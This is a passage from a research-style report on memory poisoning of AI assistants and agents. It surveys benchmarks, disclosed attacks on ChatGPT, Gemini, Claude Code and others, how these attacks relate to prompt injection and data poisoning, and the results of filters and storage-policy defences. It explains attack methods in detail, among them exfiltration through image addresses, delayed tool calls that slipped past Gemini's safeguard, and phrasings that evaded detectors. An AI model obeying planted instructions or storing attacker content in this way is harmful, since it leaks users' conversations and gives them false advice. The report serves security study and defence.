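| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have measured an attack rate of 9.7% on Mem0, although the attack later affected about 40% of runs. This gap arose because the researchers had selected the attack text for its later effect. Without optimisation, the first-session rate was higher than the rate per later task on all five systems. Single-session tests are therefore most misleading when an attacker designs the text to act through memory.

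Same-session tests can make two models look equally safe when they aren't. In CarryoverBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both obeyed 22.9% of same-session attacks, but GPT-5.4 obeyed 8.3% of attacks through the memory file and Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 22.2%. Qwen's rate rose from 57.1% in the same session to 83.3% through scheduled tasks. The attacks differed between these groups and were few in number, but a model's same-session rate seems to be a poor guide to its rate through memory files or scheduled tasks.

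In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina in Canada describes a study of delayed attacks, conducted with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated sequences of agent behaviour under four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could look normal at every step until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks made behaviour look more suspicious, then less so, before they succeeded, so a clean result in the middle of a sequence did not prove that an attack had failed.

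The article names no models, describes no runs without an attack and gives no success rates. Without this information, the large number of sequences can't show how common slow drift is or how many harmless sequences would look equally suspicious.

A test's result also depends on what else is in memory at the time. In a second paper, *MemPoison*, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that filters can accept entries that look harmless separately but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that the risk from an agent's memory came mainly from its accumulated contents, and much less from the order in which the agent had encountered them. An agent that passes a test with an empty memory may therefore fail the same test after months of use.

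## Cases in deployed assistants

Benchmarks test agents that researchers set up themselves, while a smaller body of work covers attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code and other products as shipped. These cases rarely come with success rates, but they show how the products' makers responded. In a few other cases, companies or hobbyists published text, not as part of a test, that was meant to get into the memory of real assistants.

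### False memories and stolen conversations in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool for saving facts about the user, and the harness adds these facts to the context of later conversations. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested whether outside material could trigger the tool. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a Google document that the user refers to in a chat, an uploaded image, and a web page.

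The document and the image both planted false memories. Each bullet point in the document became a separate memory, and ChatGPT used the false memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of them at once, or delete all the real memories. ChatGPT read the web page but at first didn't save anything from it. It saved a memory at least two or three times when the page also asked for a picture, which made the save one of two chained tool calls. Telling ChatGPT to wait for a later message from the user worked a few times but was unreliable.

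So far, the false memories could only change what ChatGPT told the user. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger then combined them with a second flaw to steal conversations. The attacker again controls only a web page or document, but this time ChatGPT saves an instruction to include an image in its replies, with the user's messages written into the image's address. To display the image, which can be invisible, the app requests that address from the attacker's server, which sends the messages there. Because the instruction was in memory, every new conversation in the macOS app leaked both what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.

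OpenAI treated the leak and the false memories as separate problems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI receives a report that image addresses can leak a conversation |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adds a check on addresses, but only in the web version |
| May 2024 | Rehberger reports that outside text can create memories; OpenAI closes the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern |
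| June 2024 | Rehberger reports the combined attack |
| September 2024 | OpenAI fixes the leak in the macOS app |

After the September fix, a web page could still write to memory. Closing the leak first was reasonable, since a stolen conversation usually does more harm than a false detail about the user. But anyone who found another way to get data out of ChatGPT could again use memory to make the theft persist.

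In December 2024, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about an attack that uses a comment on a popular website. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that the attacker writes the comment to make SearchGPT, ChatGPT's search component, print instructions addressed to ChatGPT. The attack could add memories and extract them, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory. Tenable's *HackedGPT* later listed seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including the theft of information from memories. OpenAI has addressed some of the seven, according to The Hacker News.

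In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker controls a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. The file's instructions go into memory, and ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before answering any question. In Radware's demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data. Radware also extracted data by having ChatGPT display images, the same general method Rehberger had used.

Rehberger describes only his own tests and reports no victims. A careful user had some chance of noticing the attack, because ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice that linked to the new entry. After that, users could see the entry only by checking the memory settings.

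### A Gemini write that waited for an ordinary reply

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack in which the attacker controls a document that the user uploads and asks Gemini to summarise. Unlike ChatGPT's document feature, Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this safeguard by delaying the write to memory until after Gemini had read the document.

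The document was mostly harmless text about Albert Einstein, but hidden instructions told Gemini to add two things to the end of its summary. The first was an instruction to save certain details about the user if they replied "yes", "sure" or "no". The second was a question about whether the user would like to learn more about Einstein. Gemini wrote both but did not save anything to memory yet.

When the user answered the question, any of the three words met the condition, so the attack worked even if the user declined the offer. Gemini treated the save as something the user had just asked for and called the memory tool. The safeguard seems to have checked what Gemini was processing at that moment, a one-word message from the user. The attacker's condition was still in the context, but as part of Gemini's own summary.

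Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, and MPBench calls it conditional command insertion. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, he had first noticed it in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called.

Gemini saved a false nickname, an age of 102, a liking for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was to confirm that it used the false age. The demonstration was limited to false personal details.

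Rehberger reported the attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the general technique. Google rated it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. It left open whether the product team would fix it, and Rehberger's post mentions no fix. According to Techzine, Google had restricted how Gemini displays links, which closed the known route for stealing data, but took no further steps against delayed tool invocation itself.

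The low likelihood rating makes sense if most users never upload a malicious document. At the time, only paying subscribers had the memory feature, and both the planted condition and a notice about the new memory appeared on screen. The attack's need for a reply from the user is a weaker reason for the rating, because people often answer an assistant's questions.

The impact rating depends on what Gemini can do with a memory. A wrong age matters little, but a false bank account or doctor's instruction could matter a great deal. Rehberger says the harm to one person can be significant even if the attack is rare. He reports no case of anyone using it against a real user.

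### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites now have a button that opens an AI assistant with a request to summarise the page. The button is a link whose address contains the request. The website's operator writes this request and can add a second one, such as an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source.

Microsoft (2026) searched for such links among AI-related URLs in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts ("over 50" in its summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were meant to make the assistant remember something, usually that the company was an authority in its field. The most aggressive were meant to store complete advertising copy, with product features and selling points. Several came from health and finance sites, and one involved a company that sells security products.

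All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It traced the practice to ready-made tools that website owners can install, including the CiteMET software package. Their sellers market these tools as a way to get a site cited more often in AI answers.

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the request, or whether anyone later received a different recommendation. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also showed, using an invented website, that clicking a link could add the site to the memories of at least one assistant.

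The later harm appears only in invented examples. In one, a finance director clicks a summary button and, weeks later, commits millions to a cloud provider on the assistant's advice. Microsoft also says the technique is "already widespread" but doesn't give the comparison needed to support this, such as the share of all summary links that contain a request to remember something.

Microsoft describes the prompts both as running automatically after a click and as filling in the assistant's input box. If a prompt only fills in the box, the user can read it before sending it, but if it runs immediately, the only warning is the address shown when the user hovers over the link.

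These links also bypass a common defence, in which the harness marks web pages and documents as outside material. The prompt in a link arrives as the user's own message, so an instruction to remember something appears to be a direct request from the user, which a memory feature is designed to follow.

For its Copilot assistant, Microsoft lists filters for known attack patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete their memories. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, but it gives no rates from before and after these changes. Microsoft gives its security customers search queries that look for words such as "remember" and "trusted" in links, which could miss requests worded differently. The report names no victims.

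### Memory files after an attacker's program has run

The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini used only text. In Cisco's 2026 attack on Claude Code, the attacker controlled a software package and could run a program on the victim's computer. Developers routinely install packages, and a package can run its own setup program during installation. In Cisco's test, a user asked Claude Code to set up a project and agreed when it offered to install the packages the project needed.

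The setup program then overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer. In the version Cisco tested, the harness loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. The program also added a hook, a command that the harness runs before each user message, adding its output to the context. It changed the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code's memory feature would be on at every start, even if the user had turned it off.

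Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security rules and asked Claude Code where to store an API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid service. Without any warning, it recommended putting the key directly in a source file shared with other developers. It also advised against the safer options and offered to create the files.

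These two examples show that the attack can work but not how often. They also don't separate the effect of the memory files from that of the hook, since the program changed both.

Cisco worked with Anthropic on the problem, and version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt. This should make the model less likely to treat a memory as a rule, but Cisco doesn't report repeating the attack on the new version. The change doesn't stop a malicious package from editing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any program the user runs, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

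Anthropic's position has some merit, because a program that can edit memory files can usually also read the developer's files or install ordinary malware, so the victim is already compromised. But false memories can remain after someone has removed the package, and they produce bad advice that looks like the agent's own judgement. A developer who follows that advice might copy the weakness into code that other people use.

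Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He warns that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and to an agent's helper agents. The published test covers one user's computer, so his warning is a prediction about systems that share memory. Cisco mentions no victims.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reported that the security company NebuSec had gained access to the memory of Muse, Meta's personal assistant. When Muse exported an attacker's web page as a document, a flaw let the attacker run code on the cloud machine that Meta reserves for that user. The researchers could then read the user's conversations and memories, send them to an outside server, and change what Muse had stored, including what the user had told it to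 remember.

TechRadar describes no test of how Muse behaved after such a change. Meta fixed all the reported flaws before NebuSec published them, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The researchers did not reach one user's machine from another's.

### Forcepoint's simulated travel assistant

Some reports about deployed assistants are based on a much simpler demonstration. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published an example in which an attacker controls a travel advice page containing hidden text. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes how an assistant reads the page and stores a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake provider.

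Forcepoint didn't test this scenario on a real assistant, although it is plausible and earlier experiments support each step. Its demonstration is a short Python program with no language model. The program searches the example page for phrases the page was written to contain, saves what it finds and repeats it when asked about travel. The attack works because the program can't do anything else. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

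There were no victims and no vendor to fix anything. The month in the story is also invented, since the program goes from the memory write to the question in a single run.

Some press coverage gave a stronger impression. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* refers to agents remembering false facts for months, and the article reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rehberger's and Cisco's tests support this for the first three, but Forcepoint's program adds no evidence about any of them.

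### Evidence of use outside laboratories

Nearly all the evidence about deployed products comes from researchers, who carried out the attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code, Muse and, in Unit 42's case, Amazon Bedrock Agents. Many of them work for companies that sell security products and benefit from attention to such weaknesses. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the problems were real.

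The 50 prompts that Microsoft reported, which came from marketers, are the clearest evidence of people outside research trying to write to assistants' memories. The next best evidence concerns skills for OpenClaw, which are packages of instructions and code that users download from a public marketplace, unlike the procedures that Hermes writes for itself.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026) describes a skill called devinism, billed as the first AI religion. Its installer adds text to two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, one for the agent's personality and one for its working rules. Deleting the skill may leave this text in place. The skill's author calls it a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. VirusTotal reports no harm from it but notes that someone could use the same method to tell an agent to run commands without asking.

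Another skill, wake-up, installs a file of recurring tasks that OpenClaw processes every four hours. The agent then contacts the skill's server for new instructions and encourages other agents to install the skill. VirusTotal thinks it may be an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, describes the same behavior in what appears to be the same skill, but lists it among 49 skills (about 1.9%) that are probably malicious and gives it as an example of memory poisoning.

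Most documented criminal attacks on AI agents use methods other than memory poisoning. Unit 42 found five malicious OpenClaw skills that had escaped blocking between February and May 2026. Three led to programs that steal data from Mac computers, and one recruited agents into a scheme to profit from a new cryptocurrency.

The fifth, money-radar, served much the same purpose as the marketing links. It was presented as a financial adviser and steered users towards about 60 products that earned its publisher a commission. It didn't need to save a preference in memory, because the agent downloaded the current list of products at every use, following the skill's instructions. This let the publisher change the recommendations at any time, which a fixed memory entry wouldn't allow. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

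The computer worm Mini Shai-Hulud is closer to Cisco's attack. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that it adds a hook to Claude Code's project settings, which runs the worm's program at the start of every session. The program steals login details and looks for more projects to infect. The worm persists through a configuration file, so it doesn't need a model to read or act on anything. A thief who can already run code would probably prefer this to a false memory, because the harness runs a hook every time, whereas a model may ignore its memory.

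Rehberger, Microsoft, Cisco and VirusTotal don't identify anyone harmed by a poisoned memory, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. Someone who gets a biased recommendation has little reason to suspect a link they clicked weeks earlier, and Microsoft searched links in email, not what assistants had stored in memory.

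## How memory poisoning relates to prompt injection and data poisoning

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, also described memory poisoning. The researchers built a chat application on GPT-4 and gave it a simple store for notes. In one session, the model read an injection that made it save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the attacker's harmless instructions again and talked like a pirate.

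This was one demonstration with prepared content, and the attack returned only because the user asked for the old notes. Hermes and ChatGPT now load saved memories without such a request. Greshake and colleagues treated persistence as one of many things an attacker could achieve with prompt injection. They also warned that a model might write an injection into a memory that other applications share. Later researchers disagree about whether an attack that persists in memory is still prompt injection.

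### One false bank account in three attacks

Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices, and an attacker wants the money owed to one supplier. In a prompt injection, the attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The attack works only if the assistant reads the email in the same session in which it makes the payment. Once the email leaves the context, the next payment should go to the right account.

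In memory poisoning, an attacker's email gets the assistant to save the attacker's account number as a supplier's. A month later, the real supplier sends a real invoice, and the assistant pays the attacker. Deleting the email doesn't help, because the false account number is now in memory.

In data poisoning, the attacker publishes documents that link the supplier's name to the false account, then waits for a developer to train a model on them. Any company that uses the model could be at risk. This is the least realistic version, because an assistant would normally look up an account number instead of recalling it from training.

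| | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Text in the current context | Text in external memory or a carried-forward summary | The model's parameters |
| When the attacker must act | Before the model reads the material in the target session | Before a write to memory, possibly weeks before the harm | Before the developer collects the training data |
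| How long the effect lasts | Until the text leaves the context | Until someone deletes the entry, or newer entries outrank it | Possibly as long as the model is in use |
| What activates it | The model reads the text | The harness loads the entry, or a search returns it | A trigger phrase or a related subject in the input |
| Whom it affects | The user of that session | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Potentially anyone who uses the model |
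| How to remove it | Remove the text from the context or end the session | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Retrain the model, or try further training on clean data |

### The case that it is delayed prompt injection

In their study of ElizaOS, Patlan and colleagues put both attacks into one framework. They write an agent's context at time $t$ as

$$c_t=(p_t,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is outside data, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the history in memory. An indirect prompt injection adds the attacker's text $\delta$ to the outside data:

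$$c_t^*=(p_t,\ d_t\oplus\delta,\ k,\ h_t)$$

If the agent stores what it made of that context, a later context becomes

$$c_t^*=(p_t,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_{t-1}\oplus c_{t-1}^*)$$

The attacker's text now arrives through the history, and the outside data can be clean. In the example, $\delta$ is the email with the hidden instruction, and next month's history contains the false account. On this view, memory poisoning is a prompt injection whose effect comes later.

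Many of the attacks on real products fit this description. Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents and the two command attacks in MPBench all depend on the model obeying an instruction in outside text. A model that never obeyed such instructions would stop these attacks before anything reached memory.

However, the framework also includes attackers who edit the memory database directly, as Patlan and colleagues did in one of their experiments. These attackers can add a false entry without a model first reading an injection. The framework therefore shows that the attacks have the same structure, but not that all memory poisoning starts with a prompt injection.

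### The case that it is a different attack

Dash and colleagues argue that prompt injection and memory poisoning are fundamentally different, partly because an injection has to be in the context every time it works, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. This reason doesn't rebut the view that memory poisoning is delayed prompt injection, because that view already accounts for the difference in timing.

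Their better reason is that a plausible false fact contains no instruction. The attacker's email could look like an ordinary notice that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant saves the new account because keeping supplier details up to date is part of its job. Even a model that ignored every instruction in outside text might save the account.

In MPBench, Hermes stored false facts and false records of past tasks more often than explicit commands. OpenClaw also stored false records more often than explicit commands, but it stored false facts less often.

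The disagreement is partly about definitions. The false bank notice is a prompt injection if the term covers any outside text that changes a model's behaviour, but not if it covers only instructions placed for the model to follow. The narrower meaning is more useful because following planted instructions and believing false information need different remedies. An assistant that refused all instructions in emails would still have to check a change of bank details with the supplier.

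A false statement can also do harm without being stored in memory, for instance if the assistant reads it and pays an invoice the same day. Whether the text contains an instruction is therefore a separate question from whether the system stores it.

| | The text gives an instruction | The text makes a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the same session | The reply on X that got ElizaOS to send ether | A false bank notice followed by a payment the same day |
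| Harm after storage | The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock; *Zombie Agents* | False facts and records in MPBench; *MemoryGraft*; the false approval in pi's summary |

Only the second row describes memory poisoning. Its left cell supports the view that memory poisoning is delayed prompt injection, and its right cell counts against it.

### Documents a model reads but does not train on

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and putting the best matches into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Like memory poisoning, corrupting the collection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the agent hasn't written the false text itself.

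Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, chose questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ and a false answer $R_i$ for each. The attacker adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to a collection $D$ and tries to maximise the share of questions that get the false answer:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the search, which returns the texts that best match the question. Each planted text has to rank highly in the search and also lead the model to the false answer. The researchers used a different part of the text for each. A language model wrote a short passage supporting the false answer, and the attacker put the target question in front of it to make the text rank highly. This simple version needs no access to the search system or to the model that answers.

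The table compares it with three alternatives. Each attack added five texts per question, and the search returned five. "Share of results" is the share of the returned texts that came from the attacker. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are standard question sets, used here with 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia texts, respectively.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: share of results | Natural Questions: false answer given | HotpotQA: share of results | HotpotQA: false answer given |
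|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The first row shows that ranking highly isn't enough. The other rows bear on the dispute about prompt injection, because passages with no instruction did better than an instruction on both datasets. On Natural Questions, much of the gap may be due to the search returning the instruction less often. On HotpotQA, where the search returned nearly all the planted texts in each case, the instruction worked 93% of the time and the false passages 99% to 100%. So once the model had read it, a false statement was at least as effective as a command, though the tests used factual questions and an older model, PaLM 2.

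The 97% also comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so the model often saw only planted texts. The attacker also knew the exact question, which few attackers would. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a later attack, CorruptRAG, outperforms earlier ones with only one planted text per question.

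In the payment example, the attacker would change the supplier's entry in a directory that the company's assistants search. Each assistant would find the false account without having saved anything to memory. No model decides whether to keep the entry or rewords it, so the attack avoids the obstacles that defeat many attacks on memory. But the attacker needs a way to change the directory. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker has one, for example by editing Wikipedia or working inside the company.

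The boundary is less clear when an agent saves whole web pages in a searchable store. This store is a document collection, but the agent chooses what goes into it, so it also fits the definition of external memory.

### Edits timed to a training-data snapshot

Data poisoning can depend on timing too. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Editors often undo malicious changes within minutes, but developers normally train on snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot reaches it, the edit stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the live page.

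A snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the new snapshot, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is the start time of the previous one, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the time the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot reached an article nine hours after it started, the new one should also take about nine hours. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

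The attacker has to edit early enough to be in the snapshot, but late enough that nobody undoes the change first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They based these estimates on past records and made no edits themselves. They expected edit limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

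The same edit could reach a RAG system without any training, because a document collection may also come from a Wikipedia snapshot.

### Where the likeness to a context reset ends

A snapshot and a compaction both copy text at a particular moment, and the copy can outlast the original. But precise timing matters much more on Wikipedia, because editors try to remove the attacker's text. In most agents, nothing removes an injected line before compaction, which may be why the line's position made no difference to whether pi's summary kept it. Timing should matter more in a harness such as OpenCode, which clears old tool output before it summarises.

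The attacker also has different information and control in the two cases. Wikipedia published its snapshot schedule, but an outsider can't see how full an agent's context is. However, an outsider might be able to trigger a compaction with a long enough document, while they can't make a snapshot happen earlier.

A snapshot used for training keeps an attacker's edit word for word, while a summariser can reword an attacker's text, leave it out or attribute it to someone else. A false line in a summary can take effect at the user's next message, but an edit in a snapshot can't affect anyone until a developer has downloaded the snapshot, prepared the data and trained a model on it.

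That delay leaves time to correct the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A harness can't hold back a summary for a day in the same way, because the agent needs it for its next step.

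### Changes to weights and changes to stored text

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of an attacker's documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

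The planted documents had about 1,680 tokens each on average, so their share of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens was

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.00016\%$$

A few planted texts can also be enough in a very large memory or document collection, but for a different reason. During training, the model learns from every document, and a fixed number of examples seems to be enough to teach it the attacker's behaviour. A memory search returns only the few closest matches, so unrelated memories may offer little protection, however many there are.

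Memory poisoning and data poisoning differ more in how the planted material can be removed. The company can find the false account in its assistant's memory and delete it, though it may also have to look for later entries that repeat it. A trained model has no separate entry to delete. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents.

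They didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They also didn't test anything as specific as a false bank account for one supplier. Their results show how few documents an attacker may need to change a model, but not that an attacker could redirect a company's payments this way.

### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify these attacks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gives memory poisoning its own category in its list for AI agents, which came out on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the sixth entry, ASI06, as "Memory & Context Poisoning" and lists the hijacking of an agent's goals separately. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of ASI06 explains that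 the core issue is an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. Because this criterion is about persistence, it covers both stored commands and stored false facts.

The category seems broader than memory poisoning. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained*, from a company that sells security audits, includes corrupted document collections and attacks that fill the context window until legitimate content drops out. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* says the category differs from prompt injection, the first entry in OWASP's list for language models, because prompt injection ends with the session. An injection by itself does end then, but the test by Greshake and colleagues used one to write to memory, so an attack like theirs belongs in both categories.

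MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, also lists the poisoning of an agent's context as its own technique, with memory poisoning as one form of it. NIST, the US standards institute, organises its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by when the attack happens. It places poisoning mainly during training and indirect prompt injection when the model is already in use.

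Under NIST's division, memory poisoning is closer to indirect prompt injection than to data poisoning, because it doesn't involve training. That classification fits an email that orders the assistant to save a new account, but it fits less well if the email only states that the supplier has changed banks.

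## Defences before and after a memory is written

A company whose assistant receives a false notice of a supplier's new bank account has several chances to stop a wrong payment. A filter could reject the email, or a rule about what the assistant may remember could keep the account number out of memory. If the number is stored, the harness could record that it came from an email and block payment to an account with no better source. Someone could also find the false entry later and remove it, although other memories may depend on it by then.

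### Filters on incoming text

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt injection detectors on MPBench attacks and on harmless texts, then retrained or adapted three of them with memory poisoning data. In the table, the attacks with explicit signals are the two kinds of planted command and the repeated claims aimed at compaction. The attacks without explicit signals are false facts, false precedents and procedures.

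| Detector | Attacks caught | With explicit signals | Without explicit signals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
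| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to judge each text, was the best of the unmodified detectors. An assistant that reads 200 harmless emails a day would wrongly flag about two of them with PromptArmor and 90 with the original CommandSans. But PromptArmor missed more than half of the attacks that had no explicit signals, and adapting it didn't help.

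Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a plausible false fact looks like a true one. The retrained PIGuard is some evidence against this, since it caught 46.66% of the attacks that had no explicit signals, up from 18.34% before retraining. But it also raised far more false alarms, and no detector caught even half of these attacks.

Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts, a small part of the benchmark. If the test was that size, PromptArmor raised three false alarms, and its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.3% to 3%.

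These attacks weren't designed to get past a particular detector, but doing so may take little effort. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, wrote each of their attack emails in two styles. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the emails worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught none in either style.

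A filter also has to check the text that contains the attack. In Leong's office-agent experiment, two filters checked only the user's message, not the attacker's document. Two others, a classifier built from 60 examples and a small language model, did check retrieved documents, but neither flagged the false compliance memo in 360 runs. Three much larger models did flag it when Leong asked them to judge the same text, so a stronger model may catch attacks that a weaker one misses.

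### Rules for what an agent may store

Dash and colleagues recommend narrow policies that define exactly what an agent may save. They point to OpenClaw's lower rates but didn't test a narrower policy on either agent.

Torres and colleagues tested such policies as part of a defence called AM-Sentry. They set up five memory designs, including A-Mem, Mem0 and Letta, as office assistants with email and a calendar. Each assistant began with memories of an invented working week. The attacker sent an email or calendar invitation in one of 16 scenarios, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. Without a defence, the assistants stored the attacker's content in about 98% of attempts and acted on it in about 60%.

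Under the loosest AM-Sentry policy, a language model judges only whether an entry would be useful later. This stopped few malicious entries, because a false address looks as useful as a real one. With GPT-5.4-mini, about 97% of them still got into memory.

A stricter policy calculates a risk score. The model rates each entry from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its origin $o$, how far the information can be trusted $r$, its type $t$ and its future use $u$. A short program then computes

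$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

and stores the entry if $U>0.4$ and $V<0.6$. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

These numbers let the program store many untrustworthy entries. A fact has $t=0$, so $V=0$ whoever sent it. If the model rates the fact essential ($u=1$) but wholly untrustworthy ($r=0$), $U=0.6$ and the program stores it. A workflow from an untrusted email, with $o=0.2$, passes the risk test with $V=0.7\times0.8=0.56$. Under the scoring guide, that test can reject only instructions from untrusted or unknown senders and workflows from unknown ones. This probably explains why the policy let in 70% to 84% of the malicious entries with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

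Under the strictest policy, a model gives each entry seven scores, where higher means safer. The policy rejects the entry if one of these scores indicates that it could change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and otherwise combines the other six. A second model checks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the assistants stored an average of 15% of the malicious entries. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, they stored 77%.

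AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. A model drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, give instructions without a trusted source, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With the strictest policy and this screen together, the whole attack succeeded in fewer than 12% of attempts on the three larger models and 20% on Llama.

The defences did little harm to useful memory in the researchers' own test, which asked about the invented week and had the assistants carry out tasks based on it. For A-Mem, the design they report in most detail, the strictest policy or the screen lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent still chose tools about as accurately. Llama caused a larger drop because it also blocked many legitimate memories.

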